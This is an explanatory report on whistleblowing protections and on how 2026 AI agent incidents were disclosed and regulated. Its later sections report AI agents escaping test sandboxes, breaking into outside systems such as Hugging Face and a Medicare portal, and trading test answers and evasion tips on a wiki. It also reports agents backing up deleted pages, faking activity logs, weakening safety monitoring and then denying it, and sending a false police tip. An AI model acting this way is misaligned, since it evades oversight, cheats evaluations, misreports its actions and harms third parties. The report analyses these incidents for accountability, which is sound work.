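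The company has until 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March to report in New York and Illinois. In California, the deadline is 25 March if "discovering" an incident means confirming it. A sensible company would file all three reports by the earliest deadline, because California would learn of the incident from the other states anyway.

If a manager decides on 2 March to tell nobody, the failure to report is itself a violation in New York and Illinois after Thursday morning. An Illinois employee can disclose it to the attorney general at once. A New York employee would normally have to raise it with a supervisor first, unless she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and will not act. In California, the company has not clearly missed its deadline until 26 March. Until then, a California employee would have to show that the incident revealed a much larger danger, or find another law that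 the company had broken, because one injured patient is far below the catastrophic threshold.

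## What happened to warnings raised inside organisations

New York usually requires workers to tell a supervisor before going to a public body. Most workers report internally first anyway, so much depends on how managers respond. In three well-known disputes, a Dutch tax authority lawyer, a Google researcher and an OpenAI executive raised objections internally. Management did not follow the lawyer's main advice. The other two left their companies, and they and their employers describe the departures very differently.

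### The Dutch childcare benefits memo

In 2014 the Dutch tax authority stopped the childcare benefits of about 300 parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven, because it suspected fraud. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer, became the benefits department's coordinator for legal quality in September 2016. A member of its management team soon asked her to look into the case, which the National Ombudsman was investigating. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled for one of the parents. Two days later Palmen put her advice in writing.

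She concluded that the authority had acted reprehensibly, that stopping the benefits had been illegal, and that the parents deserved compensation, according to DutchNews' *Senior civil servants did see ‘explosive’ benefit scandal memo* (2021). According to a summary of the memo by the Dutch tax publisher Nextens, some of the parents' objections had gone unanswered for over two years, and the authority had relied on the wrong legal grounds.

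Nextens reported that nobody acted on the advice. But PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), an inquiry the finance ministry later commissioned, reports that the management team discussed the memo at an away day on 14 March and agreed on two actions. One working group redesigned the department's decision procedures and finished in June 2018. Another met twice, and some of its members then negotiated with a lawyer for some of the parents.

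The department still wanted parents to produce evidence before it would compensate them. The working group also opposed the settlement agreement that Palmen had proposed, because parents could not have appealed against it. The parents' lawyer wanted a single sum for all her clients and objected to the demand for documents, which had already caused many of the problems. Management had taken up the problem but rejected the proposed remedy, and the parents still had no compensation when the talks stalled in June 2017.

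The memo then became hard to find. It had no date, addressee or signature, and nobody sent it to the management team's secretary for filing. In autumn 2018 auditors searched a shared drive for documents about the case, but they checked only file and folder names and missed it. When the memo resurfaced in June 2019, an official asked a colleague not to circulate it or save it in the ministry's document system. The official later said the request was meant to keep the reconstruction of the memo's history clean.

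In August 2020 Palmen sent the memo to the employee collecting documents for a parliamentary inquiry. The employee did not pass it on, because it had never reached the deputy director-general or anyone more senior. Members of parliament noticed a reference to the memo in a draft fact sheet and asked for it. They received a redacted copy on 20 October 2020, three years and seven months after Palmen wrote it.

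How far up the memo went is still in dispute. In June 2021 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw reported that the most senior officials must have known of it, because they attended a crisis meeting in June 2019 where it was discussed. PwC found that 24 employees had received the memo by email, but found no evidence that it had reached the minister, the state secretary or the two top officials. Those two officials did receive the draft fact sheet that mentioned it. One member of the 2017 management team refused an interview, so the inquiry left some questions unanswered.

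### Nationality and the risk model

The Eindhoven case began with reports from a municipal health service that supposedly pointed to fraud. In 2019, an internal reviewer concluded that the authority had investigated these reports inadequately. The same department also used a risk-classification model that automatically selected benefit applications for staff to check, with the applicant's nationality as one of its indicators.

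The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined this in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, completed in July 2020. It found the indicator unlawful because the department could have used less intrusive data, and discriminatory because nothing justified treating applicants differently by nationality. It reached the same conclusions about using nationality in searches for organised fraud. The department had also broken the law by keeping records of Dutch applicants' second nationality.

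Someone had warned the regulator about this in April 2017, weeks after Palmen wrote her memo. The informant said the department listed second nationalities in spreadsheets, and suspected it of checking foreign applicants more often. When the regulator asked, the tax authority replied in July 2017 that it had no data on second nationalities and did not select applicants for extra checks by nationality. The department's director admitted in April 2019 that this answer was partly wrong and partly incomplete. The regulator inspected the offices the same month.

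The external report therefore took more than three years to lead to a finding, almost as long as Palmen's memo took to reach parliament. The department stopped using the model in July 2020, according to the Ministerie van Financiën (2021). The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). In February 2026, the regulator was still assessing the tax authority's plan for testing its selection tools.

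Other inquiries covered the wider scandal, in which the authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The Ombudsman called the department's approach disproportionately harsh in August 2017. A government advisory committee found that the department had deliberately sought out and crossed the limits of enforcement. The parliamentary inquiry published its report, "Unprecedented injustice", in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. In December 2024 Palmen became the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents.

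### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of ever larger language models. They argued that text collected from the web over-represents some groups' views, so models trained on it reproduce stereotypes and abusive language, and that datasets had become too large for anyone to document. The paper also covered energy use and the danger that readers would mistake fluent text for understanding.

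That November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had objected to, and wrote that if Google did not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies to complain about the company's treatment of under-represented staff. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and criticised her email to the group as inconsistent with its expectations of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

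Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in a message to staff. He said the paper was submitted for internal review a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that reviewers found it ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and reducing bias. Some of Google's researchers replied that the company had checked their papers only for confidential information, not for omitted research. The conference accepted the paper after its own review. That weakens Google's argument about quality but doesn't show whether the company applied its rules evenly.

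Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had led some employees to question their place at the company, but he did not say that it had dismissed Gebru. Google reviewed the case and changed some procedures in February 2021 without publishing its findings. That month it also dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The company said she had moved confidential files outside its systems.

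Gebru's two warnings would have had different legal protection. Title VII can protect a complaint about how an employer treats its own women and minority staff, which was the subject of her email. It does not cover a general warning that language models reproduce bias, because such a warning is not about an employment practice. Her conditional offer to leave also let Google argue that it had not dismissed her. Without a dismissal or some other adverse act, a retaliation claim fails regardless of the employer's motive.

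### The dismissal at OpenAI

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for adults. He argued that giving people "a lot of freedom" in how they use AI was part of OpenAI's mission (Fortune, 2025), and promised that the company would still respond appropriately to users in a mental-health crisis. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president of product policy, opposed the plan internally and, according to Sayidali and colleagues, raised concerns about child safety.

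OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, according to the Wall Street Journal text carried by The Currency. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her contributions and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, as TechSpot also reported.

Sayidali and colleagues present the dismissal as part of a pattern of silencing insiders, but concede that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. The public facts fit both retaliation and a dismissal for misconduct. A company that wanted to remove a critic might look for a complaint against her, but an executive who criticises a product can also mistreat a colleague. The timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because people in policy jobs regularly object to launches, so almost any dismissal would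 follow an objection.

If she brought a claim in California, where OpenAI is based, she would first have to show that the law protected her objection. Labor Code section 1102.5 would protect it if she reasonably believed that the launch would break a law, such as one on exposing minors to sexual material. SB 53 would probably not help, because the risk is unlikely to count as catastrophic.

She would then have to show that the objection contributed to the dismissal. The company holds most of the useful evidence about when the colleague complained, who decided to dismiss her, whether they knew of her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar conduct. If lawyers ran the internal investigation, the company may be able to withhold some of their communications as privileged.

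If she got that far, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI. California sets employers a demanding standard, but OpenAI could meet it with a well-documented complaint from a colleague. Title VII also protects the colleague, since it covers men who report sex discrimination. A company that ignored his complaint because he had accused a prominent critic would fail him.

Retaliation can be difficult to prove even when the original report was right, because the report's accuracy doesn't establish why the employer dismissed the person who made it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates AI companies' safety practices, describes the case of Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in London. She reported a manager whom Google later dismissed for gross misconduct, and then lost her own job in a restructuring. An employment judge rejected all three of her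 claims, including her whistleblowing claim.

### How often internal reports lead to retaliation

One of the largest studies of everyday whistleblowing, led by A. J. Brown (2008), surveyed 7,663 public servants in 118 Australian agencies. About 97% of those who had reported wrongdoing in the public interest had first done so internally, and about 90% never reported it outside their agency. About 22% said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly as a result. The true share who were treated badly may be higher, because the survey relied on people's own accounts and missed anyone whose employer had already forced them out.

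Researchers who start from scandals find much more retaliation. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Most whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample of famous cases also suffered retaliation.

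These numbers are compatible because the Australian survey includes routine complaints that a manager settled in a week, while the fraud study includes only serious matters that became public. An analyst who reports a fault that is cheap to fix probably faces a risk closer to that in the Australian survey. The fraud cases are a better comparison if her finding threatens the company's main product.

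AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal law. AIWI uses this figure to warn that reporting internally may increase the risk. The figure does not show that, because comparing the two routes requires knowing what share of the people who use each one suffer retaliation. If 97% of people report internally first and both routes are equally dangerous, about 97% of retaliation cases will involve people who reported internally.

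There is some evidence that internal reporting improves outcomes. Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed more than a million reports from the hotlines of US public companies, supplied by the firm that ran the hotlines. A one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over the following three years. This is a correlation, and it may arise because well-run companies have both busier hotlines and less misconduct. Still, it counts against the common assumption that a large number of reports is a bad sign.

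A randomised experiment offers firmer evidence about anonymity. Boudreau, Chassang, González-Torres and Heath surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by telephone about harassment by managers. For some workers, the system recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so nobody could tell whether a particular complaint was real. After the researchers corrected for the false complaints, the rate of reported physical harassment in this group was almost 6%, compared with 1.5% among the other workers, an increase of 290%. Most victims had evidently kept quiet when a manager might have traced the answer to them.

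### What AI companies offer

An AI company's own policy determines who reads a report first, but gives staff only weak protection. AIWI points out that internal policies normally create no enforceable rights and most US technology companies reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

In October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which is thirteen pages long, replaced that three-page document. Anthropic has published a policy on breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but keeps its broader whistleblowing policy internal. Google and Meta publish codes of conduct that describe some reporting channels. xAI has no public policy.

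The table combines these documents with the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute, whose scores are in the last column. "None found" means the institute gave no points for the feature, though the feature may still exist.

| Company | Who receives reports | Anonymous reports with replies | Separate route for complaints about executives | Contractors covered | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
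| Anthropic | For framework breaches, the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | None found | Yes | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Channels in Google's code of conduct | None found | Yes | Yes | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Managers, compliance, HR, legal, security or a hotline | Yes | Assessors disagree | Yes | 5.4 |
| Meta | Internal channels; a separate AI process is in development | None found | None found | Yes | 4.7 |
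| xAI | An internal function, not described publicly | None found | None found | None found | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral each scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. A low score partly reflects how little a company publishes about its internal reporting channel. Mistral, for example, is a French company with well over 50 staff, so EU law requires it to run a channel whether or not it publishes the details.

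How OpenAI handles a report about bias depends on how the worker describes it. Its policy lists harmful "biased" outputs from a model among its examples of AI safety concerns. The compliance team reviews such concerns with experts and may refer them to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the policy expressly does not treat this process as a formal investigation. A suspected breach of law counts as misconduct, for which OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, investigate, and give an update within 30 days. An engineer who thinks a model discriminates unlawfully should therefore say so in the report, not just describe its outputs as skewed.

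Some contractors must report to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI staff or is an emergency. The EU appendix also suggests that workers may be protected if they go public after reporting "internally and/or" to an authority without result. This simplification is risky because, under the directive, an unanswered internal report is not enough by itself to protect a worker who goes public.

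### How outside groups rate the policies

AIWI compared OpenAI's old policy with the EU directive and with good-practice principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. It had lawyers and academics review the analysis, and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In January 2026, AIWI judged that the new policy met eight of them significantly or partly, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so AIWI cannot claim all the credit for the changes.

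AIWI found no right of appeal in OpenAI's policy, no binding promise against retaliation beyond what the law requires, and no figures on how well the system works. The policy also omits some duties under California's SB 53, such as monthly updates to people who report anonymously and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may carry these out anyway, but workers can't rely on them without being told about them.

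The Future of Life Institute used a broader method. It scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 features, in five groups ranging from reporting channels to AI-specific protections. It based most of the features on the EU directive and two international standards, and gave a zero where it had no information. The overall score is the average of the five group averages. The institute also used the companies' own survey answers as evidence, which explains how Google could come second without publishing a full policy.

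The differences between the top three mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although the company's published policy describes it. Full marks for this would raise OpenAI's average from 5.4 to 5.6, level with Google. But the institute also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, and AIWI found no such process in the policy. Removing those points would bring the average back to 5.4.

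Every leading company scored lowest on governance of the whistleblowing system itself. None received any points for measuring results, such as how many reports led to action or how many whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and none publishes such figures. Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, so confidentiality is not a convincing reason to withhold them. Without such figures, employees have to judge a reporting channel by its written rules and what they have heard about earlier cases.

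Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the institute's reviewers concluded that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

### An escalation route for a suspected bias pattern

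The disputes and studies above suggest the following route for an analyst who finds that her company's hiring tool disadvantages women.

1. **Write a memo that someone else can find.** She should give it a date, an addressee, her name and a title that states the problem, then file it where the company keeps its decisions. Palmen's memo had none of the first three, and auditors who searched by file name missed it. If the analyst fears retaliation, she can use an anonymous channel instead, after checking whether her figures would identify her.

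2. **Name the suspected breach of law.** At OpenAI the wording can determine whether a report leads to an investigation, just as it can determine whether Title VII protects the person who made it.

3. **Send it to someone who does not run the tool.** Compliance should receive the report at the same time as her manager. Palmen's advice stayed with the department whose decisions she had criticised, and PwC found no sign that it left the department before June 2019.

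4. **Ask the company to stop automated rejections while it investigates.** The Dutch parents went without a remedy while officials argued over evidence and the form of a settlement. A person can review the affected applications in the meantime, and the company should keep the model and its logs unchanged.

5. **Ask for a written answer to each recommendation.** The Dutch working group kept no minutes of its meetings. A manager who has to write "we reject this, because" is less likely to let the main proposal disappear behind a minor improvement.

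6. **Keep a lawful record, and take legal advice early.** The analyst should note when she reported, who knew, and what her appraisals said beforehand, since a later claim may depend on those facts. She should not copy applicants' files or move confidential documents to a private account. Google gave the removal of files as its reason for dismissing Mitchell. Nor should she offer to resign if the company refuses, because Google treated Gebru's conditional offer as a resignation.

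7. **Set a date for going to a regulator.** Thirty days is a reasonable limit for an ordinary case, and matches the time in which OpenAI promises an update on misconduct. She should go sooner if a legal reporting deadline is running, if someone tells her to delete evidence, or if a statute protects only people who have contacted an authority.

8. **Tell the regulator how to check the company's reply.** She can name the system, the data field and the report that contains the selection rates. The Dutch regulator received a correct tip in April 2017 and a false denial three months later, and did not inspect the department's systems until 2019.

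## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how they were reported

In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, repeatedly entered or acted on the computer systems of outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed most of the known cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had confirmed others. No injuries have been reported. The developers often knew about an incident weeks before the public did, so they had to decide whom to tell and how soon, with little clear guidance from the law.

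### Five incidents

**Hugging Face.** In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards switched off and in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They obtained limited private data and various credentials. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security alert. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July.

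On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of earlier agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The company wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

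From May, OpenAI agents used DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, to swap test answers and advice on hiding their behaviour. The site's moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June, and the agents responded by making backups. Outside researchers found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits in late August, as Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

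**Anthropic's security tests.** Two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations and began searching its records. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. By September the company had disclosed a fourth case.

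**The Philadelphia tip.** In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. According to Fortune, the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

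| Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Notice to a regulator | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter outside systems, from April | Anthropic's review, from 23 July | Yes, according to Anthropic | European Commission, before publication | 30 July (three cases); a fourth by 9 September |
| OpenAI agents take over DSEwiki, from May | OpenAI, weeks before September, according to unnamed sources; outside researchers, late August | None known | European Commission, by 7 September; exact date not public | 4 September, by researchers and Reuters; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
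| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | No separate report known | 24 September, by the Australian prime minister |
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems, from 10 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19 July | By 21 July | European Commission, before OpenAI's publication | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Claude sends false tip to Philadelphia police, July | Anthropic, exact date not public | About two months after the tip | None known | 9 October |

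Australians learned of the Medicare breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI did not record the breach for the first 54 days, then took another 29 days to email Services Australia. The remaining 14 days passed after the government received the email. Services Australia read it about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. According to press reports collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

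On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI agent had breached one of the government's own portals five weeks earlier, but nobody in the government knew about it yet.

### The EU rule for the most capable models

Since August 2025, Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems but did not change this duty. Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover it.

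The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The Act itself does not specify a number of days.

| Type of harm | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
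| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The second row goes beyond the Act, because Article 3(49) covers a cyberattack only if it leads to one of the four harms listed there. Companies that signed the Code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have therefore accepted a deadline for reporting some events that the Act may not require them to report. Signatories are also expected to provide updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

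The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the information the Code asks for, including the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a company does not admit wrongdoing by filing a report.

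Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, request access to models and evaluate them. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. The Next Web reported that the unit that uses these powers had 36 people.

### Whether the companies had to report to the EU

The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack, so it fits the Code's five-day category well. It is less clear whether it was a serious incident under the Act, because someone would have to show serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights, for example through the private data the agents obtained.

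OpenAI could also argue that Article 55 did not cover the main model involved. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the article's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and that the model chiefly responsible for the break-in was an internal prototype. This argument has two weaknesses. The Act's preamble refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and development comes before release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a prototype, also took part and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If that model was on the EU market by July, OpenAI could not rely on the prototype's status for the whole incident.

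According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the AI Office "bilaterally" before going public. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI therefore contacted the Commission within two days of its own alert, well within the Code's limit. Whether either company followed up with a formal report is not public.

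The only formal report that the Commission has publicly confirmed is about the wiki incident, which fits the definition worst. Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from it, and anyone may edit the site. A cybersecurity researcher told Reuters that the agents' tampering with the site amounted to a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed this. The Commission's spokesman confirmed the report on 7 September but would not say when OpenAI submitted it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. That date would settle whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". If OpenAI's officials had known about the incident for weeks and reported it only the weekend before the spokesman's confirmation, the Commission would have good reason to ask why.

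The Medicare breach is the first of the five that OpenAI is known to have recorded after the Commission gained its power to impose fines. If it was a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's deadline for reporting it was 17 August at the latest. OpenAI could reply that the agent read program files and settings, left one small test file and took no personal data, which is less serious than what happened at Hugging Face. It could also argue that the harm was in Australia, although Article 55 does not limit the duty by location. No report of the breach to the AI Office is publicly known.

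Anthropic's test incidents raise the same questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs and that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Both look like cyberattacks, though their seriousness depends on the damage. The false tip in Philadelphia was neither a cyberattack nor one of the Act's four harms, so Anthropic almost certainly had no EU duty to report it.

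### California's threshold

California's SB 53 covers a narrower set of events, and three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The office later said the law was not meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

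That is clearly right for the kinds of incident that require harm. The fourth kind, deceiving the developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, is harder to rule out. Mission Local reports that METR, a research organisation that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the outcome partly to the law's exclusion of safety evaluations. But that exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit this sort of deception. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. The state could still be right that the faked logs did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement. However, Snow testified sixteen days before METR published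 its findings, and his office has not said publicly whether it has reconsidered.

Two later OpenAI cases are closer to the statute's wording. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, but called over-persistence a possible "benign" one. The false denial was plainly deception, so the only open question under the statute is whether there was a catastrophic risk.

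None of the other incidents in the table appears to meet California's definition. Nobody was hurt in the Medicare breach or in Anthropic's tests, and the false tip deceived the police rather than the developer. The wiki agents discussed how to avoid detection, so that incident arguably fits the fourth kind in the definition. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and their definitions are so similar to California's that they would have changed little.

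California closes these reports to public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), so the public cannot check whether anyone has filed one until the state publishes its first summary in January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the legislature's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

### Investigations and proposed laws

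The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began over the summer. CBS News reported that the FTC had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

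In its investigation, the FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. It has no rule requiring developers to report a break-in by an AI agent, so a case based on silence alone would be weak. The case would be stronger if a company had told customers that it kept its test models securely contained, knowing this was false. The FTC could therefore penalize a company for a misleading statement about safety but take no action against one that said nothing. It appears to have announced no findings by early December.

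California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is also investigating the Hugging Face hack, and members of Congress have asked OpenAI for records with little success. The European Commission said in September that it was "looking into" the wiki incident but has announced no enforcement steps.

Australia reacted most strongly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026). His government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review by its agencies and now has more reason to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. The tabled documents show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to. That is awkward for a government that was criticising the company's delay, though an agency has a fair reason to want a flaw repaired before it becomes public.

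OpenAI promised on 5 September that it would publish within weeks a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, by Fortune's count, most of them from May or June.

### The case for voluntary disclosure

OpenAI told the public about its part in the Hugging Face break-in two days after its own alert. SB 53 did not apply, but it would have allowed fifteen days to report to the state, which would have kept the report confidential. Five weeks later OpenAI published a full technical report on what its agents had done, and METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published an independent one. The two reports gave other developers more information than any official form would have.

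OpenAI's public post also led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began its review two days later and found break-ins it had missed since April. If OpenAI had only sent a confidential report to a state office, Anthropic might have kept running the same faulty tests for months. Companies can't learn from each other's incidents in this way if a reporting law keeps everything secret.

Companies also argue that they need time to investigate, because a first account may be wrong. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI explained the Medicare delay by saying it had wanted to give the Australian agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

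OpenAI's own conduct in July shows that it didn't need to wait. OpenAI (2026) described its first post on Hugging Face as preliminary and updated it twice in the next eight days. One update disclosed that the models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services. The first version was incomplete but still useful. Services Australia likewise needed only a short description of the flaw to start repairs, and until it had one, the portal remained open to anyone else who found the flaw.

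### The case for a duty to report

Critics object most to letting companies choose which incidents to disclose. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki incident because it considered the misaligned behaviour "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. This may have been a sincere judgement about research value, but the public could not check it until outsiders found the wiki. Within days, researchers had identified more than ten further sites that OpenAI's agents had used, according to Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*.

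How a company classifies an incident also affects how it responds. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident, for which companies have long-established procedures that include telling the victim. It treated the wiki case as a misalignment incident, for which it had no disclosure standard. The agents did similar things in both cases, exchanging unauthorised messages and looking for ways to cheat.

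Outside reviews help only as far as the company allows. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could examine 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Anthropic gave METR broader terms. It says METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period and employees may share confidential information with METR. This arrangement is much better, but Anthropic was not required to offer it.

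A reporting deadline cannot start until the company knows about the incident, which is the main limit of a legal duty to report. In the Medicare breach, a five-day deadline running from 12 August would have brought the notice forward by 24 days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. The wiki is a similar case, because outsiders found it without the company's help. A useful law would therefore have to require developers to monitor their agents and review old logs, as well as report what they find.

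The reporting threshold is also difficult to set. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 actions by two models in its own tests. A regulator that received a report on every such action from every developer could easily miss the important ones. California avoids that problem with a narrow definition, but the state treated the first large break-in by AI agents as falling outside it.

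A better trigger would be unauthorised access to someone else's system. A company can confirm that this has happened without predicting a catastrophe or waiting for an injury. The trigger would cover Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and Anthropic's test incidents, but not the false tip, which Claude sent through a form open to the public. It might also leave out the wiki, so it would not cover every incident that worries safety researchers.

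Judging by the 2026 incidents, the law should require companies to send a short notice to the victim and a named authority within a few days. The detailed account could come later, so companies would still have time to investigate. The authority should publish at least the date and type of each incident, because other developers can't learn from a report they don't know exists. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, have since called for the state's SB 53 to be strengthened, so the two sides of the debate are closer than they were.

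### Whether a worker revealed any of this

No worker appears to have been the first to reveal any of the five incidents. Hugging Face's security team, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reviews and a group of outside researchers brought them to light. Insiders may still have added to what the public knows about the wiki. OpenAI confirmed that incident one day after the researchers published, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet.

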